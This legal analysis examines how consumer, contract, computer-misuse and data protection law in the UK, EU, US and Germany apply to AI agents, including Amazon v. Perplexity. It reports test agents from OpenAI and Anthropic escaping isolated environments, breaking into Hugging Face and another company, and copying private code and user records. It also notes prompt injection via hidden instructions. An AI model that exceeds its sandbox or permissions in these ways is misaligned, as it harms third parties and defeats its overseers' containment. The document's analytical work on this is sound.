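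### The UK regulators' joint statement

On 30 October 2026 four UK regulators published a joint statement through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom. The statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), concerns personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for individual consumers. It covers the regulators' current work, their plans to cooperate and how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents. On 16 November the regulators wrote to ministers setting out what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026). When Meta launched its agent Muse in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) repeated that the same consumer protection rules apply to it as to any other product.

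DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on behalf of users, but the regulators' view of responsibility is conventional. CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* states that a business is responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or provides the agent. Breaches of consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Consumer law puts duties directly on the business, so the comparison with an employee does not depend on vicarious liability, and the CMA does not need to show that the agent itself committed a wrong.

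A joint statement can settle how four authorities intend to enforce their own rules, and it makes it hard for a firm to claim later that it thought agents were exempt. It cannot amend a statute or bind a court. As RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, even the CMA's more detailed guidance is not legally binding. A customer who wants to enforce an agent's promise still needs a claim that a court recognises, such as one in contract or misrepresentation. Personal agents raise the reverse question of when a consumer is bound by a purchase their own agent made. Frankfurt Kurnit regards that question as unsettled in the US, and UK regulators cannot decide it for private parties.

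### The insurer's promise and the supplier's terms

German law governs the claims agent's promise of 1,900 euros. The promise matters only if the policy does not cover the bill, because otherwise the insurer owes the money anyway. Germany has no equivalent of section 14, but its courts generally treat an automated declaration as that of the company operating the system. In a 2012 case about an airline booking, the Federal Court of Justice held that the meaning of a declaration to an automated system depends on how a human recipient could reasonably understand it, not on how the system would process it. By the same standard, the customer, who did not know about the 500-euro limit, could reasonably read an email from the insurer's claims address as the insurer's own commitment. A US court would probably also attribute the promise to the insurer, under the doctrine of apparent authority, although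 the customer would still have to prove the other elements of a contract.

The insurer might try to rescind the promise for mistake. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice allowed an online shop to do this after its software had changed a laptop's price from 2,650 to 245 euros and an automatic reply had accepted an order. But a person at the shop had chosen the right price, whereas no one at the insurer had formed any view of this bill. The agent's error looks more like poor judgement, for which German law does not normally allow rescission. Even if the insurer could rescind, it might owe compensation to a customer who had spent money in reliance on the email. The customer's claim would fail if he or she had hidden an instruction in the original message.

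The supplier has a weaker case. It saw a valid login and a click, and section 14 of the UETA would not void the contract merely because two programs had concluded it. But the insurer had given the agent access to fetch invoices, and a clerk with that job would not normally have power to agree to new prices. A supplier that requires users to accept terms before they can see an invoice should know that whoever fetches the invoice is likely to be the one who clicks. The supplier's case would be stronger if the insurer had registered the account as one that could accept terms, or if the insurer read the new terms and went on ordering, which could amount to approval.

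If a human employee had accepted the terms without authority, and the insurer refused to approve them, section 179 of the German Civil Code would let the supplier claim performance or damages from that employee, unless the supplier knew or should have known that the employee lacked authority. Such a claim is worthless against an AI agent, and the insurer likewise cannot recover anything from the agent if it must honour the promise to its customer. The insurer can recover from the vendor if their contract provides for that, but as Frankfurt Kurnit notes, such a contract does not bind consumers or regulators.

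## When an agent's entry into a computer is unauthorised access

A court can hold the insurer to its agent's email without asking what anyone at the insurer knew, because under contract law the result depends on how the message appeared to the customer. Hacking statutes, by contrast, punish a person for entering a computer without permission only if that person intended the entry or knew that permission was missing. When an AI agent enters a computer, the people behind it may not know which computer it is entering.

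### The elements of the US and UK offences

Congress passed the first version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1984, mainly to protect government computers and those holding financial data. The Act now covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which means nearly every machine on the internet. Its broadest offence, section 1030(a)(2), applies to anyone who intentionally accesses such a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and thereby obtains information. Section 1030(a)(5) adds offences for damaging a computer. One of these requires only recklessness, meaning that the person consciously took an unjustified risk of causing damage. Victims can also sue if they lost at least 5,000 dollars within a year.

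Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers access to programs and data, whether or not any harm follows. Section 3 covers acts that impair a computer or its data. HSF Kramer, a law firm, points out that "doing an act" under section 3 includes "causing an act to be done".

| Offence | Conduct | Missing permission | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, section 1030(a)(2) | Accessing a computer and obtaining information | No authorisation, or access beyond it | Intentional access |
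| CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer and causing damage | No authorisation | Intentional access, and recklessness about the damage |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Causing a computer to perform a function | The intended access is unauthorised | Intent to secure access to a program or data, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Doing an act in relation to a computer, or causing one | The act is unauthorised | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intent to impair or recklessness about impairing |

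All four offences require a person, which can be a company.

A person who deliberately uses an agent to break into a computer is still criminally liable. Section 1 does not require the intruder to succeed or to have a particular computer in mind. Someone who tells an agent to break into any company it can find therefore commits the offence once the agent starts trying, even though the agent chooses the victim. The law is less clear when a user is allowed to access a system but its owner objects to the user's agent doing so, or when nobody intended the agent to access the system.

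### Whose permission counts

Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. Users let it into their Facebook accounts, and during a promotion it caused messages to go to their Facebook friends. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter, but Power carried on. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held Power liable under the CFAA. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the decision means that a platform can shut out a third party even if users have given that party their passwords, and that access after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorised. On that reading, a user's consent gives an agent provider little protection once the website has objected.

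The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because liability under the Act depends on whether a person may enter a particular part of a computer, whatever their purpose. It compared this to a gate that is either up or down. It did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close the gate or whether a contract or policy can too. A year later, in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data in bulk from public web pages is not access without authorisation.

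*Van Buren* also defined access as entering a computer system or a particular part of it. In *Power Ventures*, the judges had assumed that Power entered Facebook's computers, and that assumption became important when the defendant was an agent provider.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that it would not admit the company's agents, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant with a "user-agent string", a label in a browser's requests that would have let Amazon block it.

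Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. On 9 March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, granted a preliminary injunction after indicating that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", which follows the reasoning in *Power Ventures*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026), the order required Perplexity to stop using Comet to make purchases on Amazon for shoppers. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect.

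On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Judge Smith wrote for the court that "whoever" in the CFAA refers to a person or company, and that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore asked whether Perplexity had used this tool to enter Amazon's computers. Only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon's servers. Perplexity received screenshots from the user's computer and sent instructions back to it. The court held that these activities alone did not amount to entry, and that it was the user who had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

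The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because the judges in that case had never discussed what access meant. It also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in a civil suit such as Amazon's, because the same words define both the civil claim and the crime. If Perplexity's access were unauthorised, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and the court thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose shoppers to prosecution.

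This argument from lenity is more convincing than the one about access. Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for navigating Amazon's site, so Perplexity played a large part in what happened there. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user could be seen as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in, according to a wire report carried by Stockopedia. The court's answer depends on the route the data took. If the same instructions had gone to a browser on Perplexity's own servers, the court might have decided the other way, although the purchase would have been identical for Amazon and the shopper. The court's reasoning is weakest on California's own computer crime statute, which also covers a person who causes access to a computer. Sending a browser instructions on where to click arguably causes access, but the court held that the claim under this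 statute would probably fail for the same reason.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as a win for user control and for research and journalism about online platforms. It argues that computer crime laws should not penalise tools that automate people's access to their own information. On the other side, News/Media Alliance (2026) had argued that Perplexity itself accessed a protected computer, and that entering a site despite a ban on agents violates the CFAA. It said that news organisations depend economically on controlling access to their content. Both interests are real, but a criminal statute is too imprecise to be a good way to choose between them.

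The court limited its decision to the meaning of access and to the facts before it. It wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and that Perplexity might still be liable under other areas of law, such as tort, or if it exercised more control over the Assistant. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the court also left undecided whether Perplexity had authorisation and whether Amazon had proved the required $5,000 in losses. McCarthy (2026) welcomes the result in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* but acknowledges that *Power Ventures* remains binding in the Ninth Circuit.

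Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. According to MLex (2026), it mainly argued that the court had not deferred to Judge Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. The court denied the request on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The case then returned to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the alleged contradiction concerns how the Assistant reaches Amazon, it could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling.

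### Suing over terms of service instead

Amazon's latest complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law. The Ninth Circuit had written in a footnote that its decision did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon took a similar position when it blocked Meta's agent Muse in September, telling shoppers in a pop-up that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to.

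Such a claim can be effective, as *hiQ* later showed. After hiQ's success on the CFAA, a lower court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data in bulk and using fake profiles. The case ended with a consent judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

In US and English law, a party that breaks a contract is usually liable whatever it knew or intended, but only a party to the contract can break it. Amazon's shoppers accepted its terms, but few retailers want to sue their own customers. A website may need another claim against an agent provider that never accepted its terms. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) mentions tortious interference, which covers a defendant who causes someone else to break a contract; trespass to chattels,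 which covers interference with property such as a server; and the US ban on circumventing technical protection for copyright works.

The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, worries that websites will put up more barriers of this kind and that people will incur liability through ordinary browsing. But he also points out that Amazon clearly said it did not want these agents, and he finds it not obvious why the law should ignore that.

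Hugging Face might have a contract claim against OpenAI, because OpenAI was its customer. The companies that Anthropic's agents entered by mistake may have had no such relationship with Anthropic. The hacking statutes matter more for an organisation that has no contract with the company whose agent entered its computers.

### An intrusion that nobody intended

The Hugging Face intrusion easily meets most elements of the CFAA offence. OpenAI both supplied the agents and set their task, so it cannot use the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about tools to attribute the access to a separate user. Hugging Face had not authorised the agents to enter, and they downloaded private code. The UK Act would apply only if the case had a sufficient link with the UK, such as a server there, and its wording raises the same problem about intent as the CFAA's.

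The argument that nobody committed an offence runs as follows:

1. Only a person can commit these offences, and an AI agent is not a person.
2. Any offence must therefore lie in something that OpenAI or its staff did. They set up a hacking test and kept it running.
3. The CFAA requires intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Section 1 of the UK Act requires intent to secure access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack test software in an isolated environment, which they were entitled to do. OpenAI says that it neither instructed nor foresaw the attack on Hugging Face.
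4. A prosecutor cannot take the missing intent from the agent. One agent's recorded reasoning did question whether the attack was authorised, but a company's guilt normally depends on what people in it knew and intended.

Section 3 of the UK Act covers "causing an act to be done", which helps a prosecutor with the second step because a person who starts an agent may well cause what the agent does. However, HSF Kramer argues that the central difficulty remains finding human conduct accompanied by the required knowledge, intent or recklessness.

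In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) dispute the third step. They argue that a prosecutor could call it reckless to give a highly capable model a hacking task with its safeguards deliberately off and a restricted link to the outside. That fairly describes the risk OpenAI took, but the provision they rely on requires more than recklessness. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) punishes a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove intent to access. HSF Kramer makes a similar point about section 3, under which a person must know that the act is unauthorised before recklessness about its effects matters. The US provision also requires damage, meaning impairment of data or systems, and copying files may not qualify.

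Cohen and colleagues also cite two cases in which software did more than its owner wanted. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner alleged that a remote software update had caused unintended damage, and the court found the allegations of intent enough for the claim to proceed. The cases show that a defendant need not direct each step or want the harm. But Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche allegedly chose to send its update to the car, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents.

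A prosecutor might make a stronger case from the warning signs that OpenAI missed in May and June, which included an agent reaching the internet without permission. US courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An English jury may find that a defendant intended a result if the defendant foresaw it as virtually certain. On the facts made public so far, OpenAI's conduct seems to meet neither standard, because knowing that agents sometimes reach the internet is different from expecting them to break into another company. A laboratory that repeated the test today with the same controls would find it harder to plead ignorance.

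The fourth step could be challenged in principle. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to ascribe intentions to AI agents would let a court treat an agent's apparent purpose as its operator's. Shumaker, another law firm, expects that statutes that depend on what a person "knows" or "intends" may force courts to decide whose intent to attribute to an agent's actions. During the Amazon hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, but the court decided the case without answering. Extending a criminal statute to cover ascribed intentions would conflict with the rule of lenity and make a company guilty because of a state of mind that none of its people had.

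On the published facts, the argument that OpenAI committed no computer-misuse offence is stronger than the replies to it. This leaves a gap in both statutes. A human employee who broke into Hugging Face in the same way would almost certainly have committed a crime, but an agent's intrusion may not be a crime if nobody intended it. Hugging Face could still bring a civil claim, such as negligence, but it could not rely on a criminal conviction to establish who was responsible.

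The gap may be narrower in Germany. The EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentional access, and German criminal law generally treats a result as intended if the defendant recognised it as a real possibility and accepted it. A developer that expected its agent to escape an isolated environment and accepted that outcome might therefore have intent, while one that seriously trusted the environment to contain the agent would not.

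### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. It directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. The order specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for later criminal or unlawful use.

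The order makes an investigation more likely, but it does not make the missing intent easier to prove. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to pursue but cannot remove an element from an offence, and the order's wording covers only access that is already illegal. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the order's effect when they conclude that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier.

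They advise companies to record each decision to lower a safeguard, including the reasons, the containment measures and who approved it. This record can help rebut an accusation of recklessness, but it can also hurt the company if it shows that someone predicted the intrusion and approved the test anyway.

### The supplier that bans agents

Suppose a supplier of the German health insurer hosts its portal in California and changes its terms to ban AI agents. The supplier writes to the insurer and the vendor that built the claims agent. Both ignore the letter, and the agent keeps fetching invoices.

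In one version, the agent works through a browser on an employee's computer, using the insurer's login. The vendor is in much the same position as Perplexity and probably has not accessed the portal. The insurer has accessed it through its employee, so the question is whether the insurer had authorisation. The supplier still admits the insurer's staff, which suggests under *Van Buren* that the insurer is authorised, and the Ninth Circuit has held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. The letter strengthens the supplier's case because it resembles the one Facebook sent to Power. But the supplier would have to persuade a court that the same person with the same password loses authorisation when software operates the browser. The Ninth Circuit's reluctance to treat Comet's users as criminals weighs against that argument.

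In the other version, the agent runs on the vendor's servers and logs in from there. The vendor looks much more like Power, an outside company that used a customer's credentials after the system's owner had told it to stop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that agents carry greater risk when they do not use the user's computer as a relay. The vendor could reply that it only hosts a tool and that the insurer is the one entering the portal. Goldman compares *Amazon v. Perplexity* with a copyright case about a remote video recorder run by the cable company Cablevision, in which the court held that the customers who pressed the button made the copies. A court might apply the same reasoning to the insurer, but *Power Ventures* is the closer precedent.

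If the portal were in the UK, the ban itself might matter more. Under section 17 of the Computer Misuse Act, access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent to access "of the kind in question". A supplier could argue that it had consented to access by staff and refused access by agents, whichever machine made the connection, though that reading is untested. Section 202a of the German Criminal Code applies only if the intruder overcomes a special protection against access. Using a valid login in breach of the ban would therefore probably not be an offence in Germany, but disguising the agent to get past a technical block might be.

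If the new terms bind the insurer, the supplier could also sue it for breach of contract. German law normally awards damages for a breach only if the party in breach was at fault, but it presumes fault, and an insurer that had ignored a letter would struggle to rebut that presumption.

The letter also makes intent and knowledge much easier to prove than in the Hugging Face case, provided that someone at each company read it. If the supplier announced its ban only in a pop-up on the portal, the agent might dismiss the message without any employee seeing it. Section 1 of the UK Act requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised, and the insurer's staff would not have that knowledge. A supplier that wants to rely on the Act should therefore send its ban to a person.

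## Personal data handled by agents

A company is much less likely to escape liability for its agent's actions under data protection law than under the hacking statutes, which may not apply if nobody at the company knew which computer the agent was entering. The main data protection duties fall on the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and they cover what its software does unsupervised. A regulator must show intent or negligence to impose a fine, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that the company's management need not have known about the breach.

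The GDPR has applied in the EU since 2018, and the UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after Brexit. Both cover personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. Reading a record counts as processing, so an agent can break the rules without changing or sending anything. The US has no general federal equivalent, although HIPAA covers health insurers and some states, including California, have privacy statutes.

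### Who is responsible when the agent chooses the steps

A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2021, the controller must decide which data to use, whom they concern, how long to use them and who may see them, but a processor may decide technical details, such as which software to run.

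An agent that picks which records to open makes a choice that belongs to the controller. The agent cannot become a controller itself, because only a person, company or public body can. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, the main chapter of its January 2026 report on agents, therefore leaves responsibility with organisations. They decide whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to accept, even though they may not fully control its behaviour.

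Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, reaches the same result by treating an agent as one of the means that a controller has chosen. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) recommends working out each company's role by considering what it would be if people did the same work without an agent. For the German health insurer's claims agent, that gives the following roles:

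| Company | What it does with customers' data | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Decides to settle claims and to use an agent for this | Controller |
| Vendor | Runs the agent for the insurer | Processor |
| Model provider | Generates the agent's next step from text that includes customers' data | Processor engaged by the vendor (a sub-processor) |
| Dental practice | Sends the insurer a patient's bill | Separate controller |
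| Website where the agent looks up public opening hours | Receives nothing that identifies a customer | None |

If the insurer ran both the agent and the model on its own machines, and the vendor had no access to them, the vendor would have no role either.

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions and needs the controller's permission to bring in sub-processors. Agents make the first requirement harder to meet. An insurer's instruction to "settle incoming claims" lets the vendor's design and the model's output largely determine which data is used. The insurer has to narrow the instruction, so it needs to know what the agent can reach. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO is asking for evidence on what developers should tell deployers so that the companies can set out their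 roles.

A vendor or model provider becomes a controller when it uses the data for its own purposes. The AEPD's example is retraining a language model on data that a customer supplied for another task. This can be lawful, but the company needs its own legal basis and must inform the people concerned. For health data it also needs an exception under Article 9, which does not include one for a commercial interest in improving a product.

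Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent does something that neither company wanted. In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian Covid app, the Court of Justice held that a controller can be fined for what its processor does, unless the processor handled the data for its own purposes, in a way incompatible with the controller's arrangements, or in a way to which the controller could not reasonably be taken to have agreed. An agent that opens the wrong file while settling a claim is still acting for the insurer, with a login the insurer gave it, so the insurer would probably remain responsible unless the vendor had promised a restriction that its product lacked.

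Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user records during a test by Anthropic, with no separate deployer involved. Anthropic set the task and supplied the agent, so it is the most likely controller of the copied data. It could argue that it never decided to collect anyone's records, but this argument is untested. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO has made enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about recent agent tests and deployments. These enquiries do not mean the ICO has found that anyone broke the law.

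### Purposes, mailboxes and memory

Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use them later in a way incompatible with those purposes. Whether a new use is compatible depends on its link to the original purpose, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person and any safeguards.

An insurer typically keeps applications, claims, complaints and marketing records in separate databases. A fixed program queries only the databases that a programmer connected to it, so someone has considered each use. An agent with logins to all of them can combine an old complaint with a new claim because doing so looks useful for the task. The insurer could try to cover such combinations by defining the purpose as "serving customers", but the ICO warns against purposes broad enough to cover every possible operation. The AEPD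 adds that using an agent is never a purpose in itself. If the agent handles the same data in the same way as the clerk it replaces, the insurer needs no new legal basis.

Data minimisation limits processing to what the purpose requires. In the AEPD's example, an organisation wants to know whether one employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list, which exposes everyone on it, or ask the organiser about that one person. Agents tend to use the first method when their tools return whole documents. To find one bill, the claims agent may load a year of correspondence with a customer, including messages about relatives. All that text then goes to the model and may remain in the vendor's logs.

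The companies and experts the ICO consulted disagreed about the remedy. Many wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may see for each purpose. Others preferred wider access from the start because agents perform better with more context. The ICO accepts that context can help but says that organisations should not give an agent access to data merely because it might be useful later. It compares this with the principle of least privilege. For the claims agent, a search tool that returns only the message with the bill attached would protect the other messages better than an instruction to ignore them, because the model would never receive them.

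Accuracy becomes a problem when agents store notes from earlier tasks to improve later ones, as many do. If a note is wrong, or the model invented it, the error can affect every later decision that uses the note. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose agent assesses a prospective tenant using incorrect information. A future agent might have drawn that information from many datasets and added its own inferences, so the company would struggle to trace the original mistake and its effects.

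Memory also complicates erasure. If the insurer grants a customer's request to delete a medical report, it can remove the file from its database while a summary remains in the agent's memory and copies remain in the vendor's logs and with the model provider. The AEPD says organisations must design memory and logs so that people can exercise their rights, and suggests separate memories for separate tasks, strict retention periods and, where possible, no stored memory at all. Separate memories also protect against prompt injection, because a message from one customer might extract details about another if all customers' cases share one memory.

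Logs can help the customer too. In *Pankki S* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a bank customer was entitled to learn when and for what purposes staff had consulted his data, but not usually which employees had done so. By the same reasoning, a claimant could ask when and why an agent opened a particular file. The insurer can explain why only if it records the task behind each query.

### Transfers abroad and impact assessments

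Each time the claims agent has to choose its next step, the software sends the text of the case so far to the model. If the model runs on its provider's servers in the US, each request exports health data. The GDPR permits exports to countries whose data protection the European Commission considers adequate, exports under safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses, and exports that fall under a few narrow exceptions. An adequacy decision covers transfers to US companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The insurer and vendor can therefore arrange the model's transfers before the agent starts work.

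Transfers through other tools are harder to arrange. An agent that is allowed to choose any online service could send a customer's diagnosis to a translation tool in a country the insurer has not considered, and the insurer cannot sign contract clauses with a company it does not know about. The AEPD recommends keeping a catalogue of approved services and limiting which of them an agent can use. It also warns that an agent may consent on someone's behalf to get access to a service. The agent that accepted the supplier's new terms could have agreed to a new use of personal data in the same way.

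An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The AEPD does not think every agent needs an assessment, but an insurer that processes health records on a large scale must carry one out. The assessment must systematically describe the planned operations. The insurer can list these for a fixed program, but an agent may take a different route each time it receives the same input. The AEPD says this makes testing before deployment fragile.

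Errors also accumulate across steps. If each step has a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, a 20-step task has about a 67% chance of being error-free. In the AEPD's example, a badly written query returns incomplete data, and the agent treats it as complete, draws the wrong conclusion and takes the wrong action.

A workable assessment therefore has to describe the agent's limits instead of its steps: the databases and tools it can reach, the actions that need approval, the maximum number of steps and the actions that staff can reverse. This is a reasonable reading of the duty, but it works only if the agent's permissions are narrow. If the agent can open every record and email anyone, a regulator will learn almost nothing from those limits about what it will do.

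### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so the person does not have to object first. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data or other special categories of data need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

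Most of an agent's actions are not decisions of this kind. The AEPD's example is an agent that finds events online and sends employees summaries based on their declared interests. To judge whether a decision has a significant effect, the authority considers whether it could substantially affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Refusing an insurance claim very probably qualifies, because it denies the customer money that may be due under a contract.

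Article 22 can apply even when software only makes a recommendation and a person makes the decision. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the German credit agency SCHUFA had calculated a score predicting whether a loan applicant would repay, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA said that it only produced the score and that its customers made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have been responsible for the decision.

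*SCHUFA* matters for agents because they often work in chains. One agent may rate an insurance claim as suspicious, another may recommend refusal and a third may write the letter. After the ruling, a court can treat the rating itself as the decision if every later step depended on it. The case involved two companies acting for their own purposes, so it does not automatically make a vendor responsible for a recommendation it produces as a processor. The insurer would remain the controller, and a court would look at what its claims handler contributed to the decision.

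Guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2017 set out the usual test for a human reviewer's contribution to a decision. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data and make more than a token gesture. Amsterdam's Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. California's rules are more explicit. They apply from January 2027 to businesses that use automated tools for decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and healthcare. A reviewer must know how to interpret the tool's output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision.

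A claims handler who signs off 300 refusals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which is rarely enough to read the bill, the policy and the agent's log. More time would not help a handler who sees only the agent's summary, because the agent has already selected the evidence. The AEPD points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's decision without enough scrutiny. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, warned in a 2025 paper that organisations assume too readily that human oversight will correct a system's errors. The AI Act's separate oversight rules for high-risk systems do not replace this test.

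People are also entitled to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman was refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. An agent's account of its own conduct is unreliable, so a company has to base its explanation on records of what the agent opened and which policy term it applied.

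The UK now has a looser rule than the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. In *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*, the law firm Howes Percival considers this relaxation especially relevant to agents because they can make or influence decisions autonomously.

| | EU GDPR | UK GDPR since February 2026 |
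|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions using ordinary data | Prohibited unless necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent | Permitted on almost any legal basis, with safeguards |
| Solely automated decisions using health or other special category data | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest if the decision is also necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law |
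| Human involvement | The text has no definition, so guidelines and courts supply the test | Must be "meaningful"; ministers can make regulations on what that covers |

UK safeguards require the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. An online shop in London that provides these safeguards can let an agent refuse refunds using ordinary data without having to meet one of the EU exceptions. The change is much smaller for a health insurer, because nearly every claim contains health data.

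### What the regulators have published

The AEPD published its 71-page guidance on 18 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). Its most practical element is the "rule of 2", a rule of thumb that an agent should combine at most two of untrusted input, sensitive data and unsupervised action. The claims agent breaks this rule by combining all three. Developers of the Chromium browser formulated the original rule in 2021 to decide when code was too risky to run, and Meta and others later adapted it to agents.

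The insurer could comply in two ways. It could have a person approve each payment and outgoing email, but that would remove much of the reason for buying the agent. Or it could accept claims only through a channel that verifies the sender and screens the contents. A login alone would not be enough, because customers themselves can submit documents with hidden instructions. A third option, denying the agent access to sensitive information, is unrealistic for health claims.

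The rule is useful because a deployer can check compliance with it before an incident and without understanding the model. But the AEPD calls it a minimum that focuses on cybersecurity. An agent could satisfy it and still use inaccurate data or read far more data than it needs. Article 32 of the GDPR also requires security appropriate to the risk.

In its TechSonar report for 2025–2026, the EDPS lists agentic AI among the technologies it monitors. It addresses its guidance to EU institutions, so an insurer does not have to follow it but can use it as a sign of how regulators think.

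The ICO has published more, but its positions are less settled. In *Next steps*, another chapter of the January report, it tells readers not to treat its early thinking as guidance. On 8 October it opened a call for evidence on six themes: security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation, and lawful processing. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the call for evidence is not binding but will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

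Rijo counted 30 separate requests in the ICO's call, which show where the ICO lacks answers. It wants real examples of how organisations assess whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. It also asks how logging can support lawful decisions made in several stages, and whether uncertainty about data protection has delayed or stopped deployments. The call closed on 20 November.

### Whether the law fits

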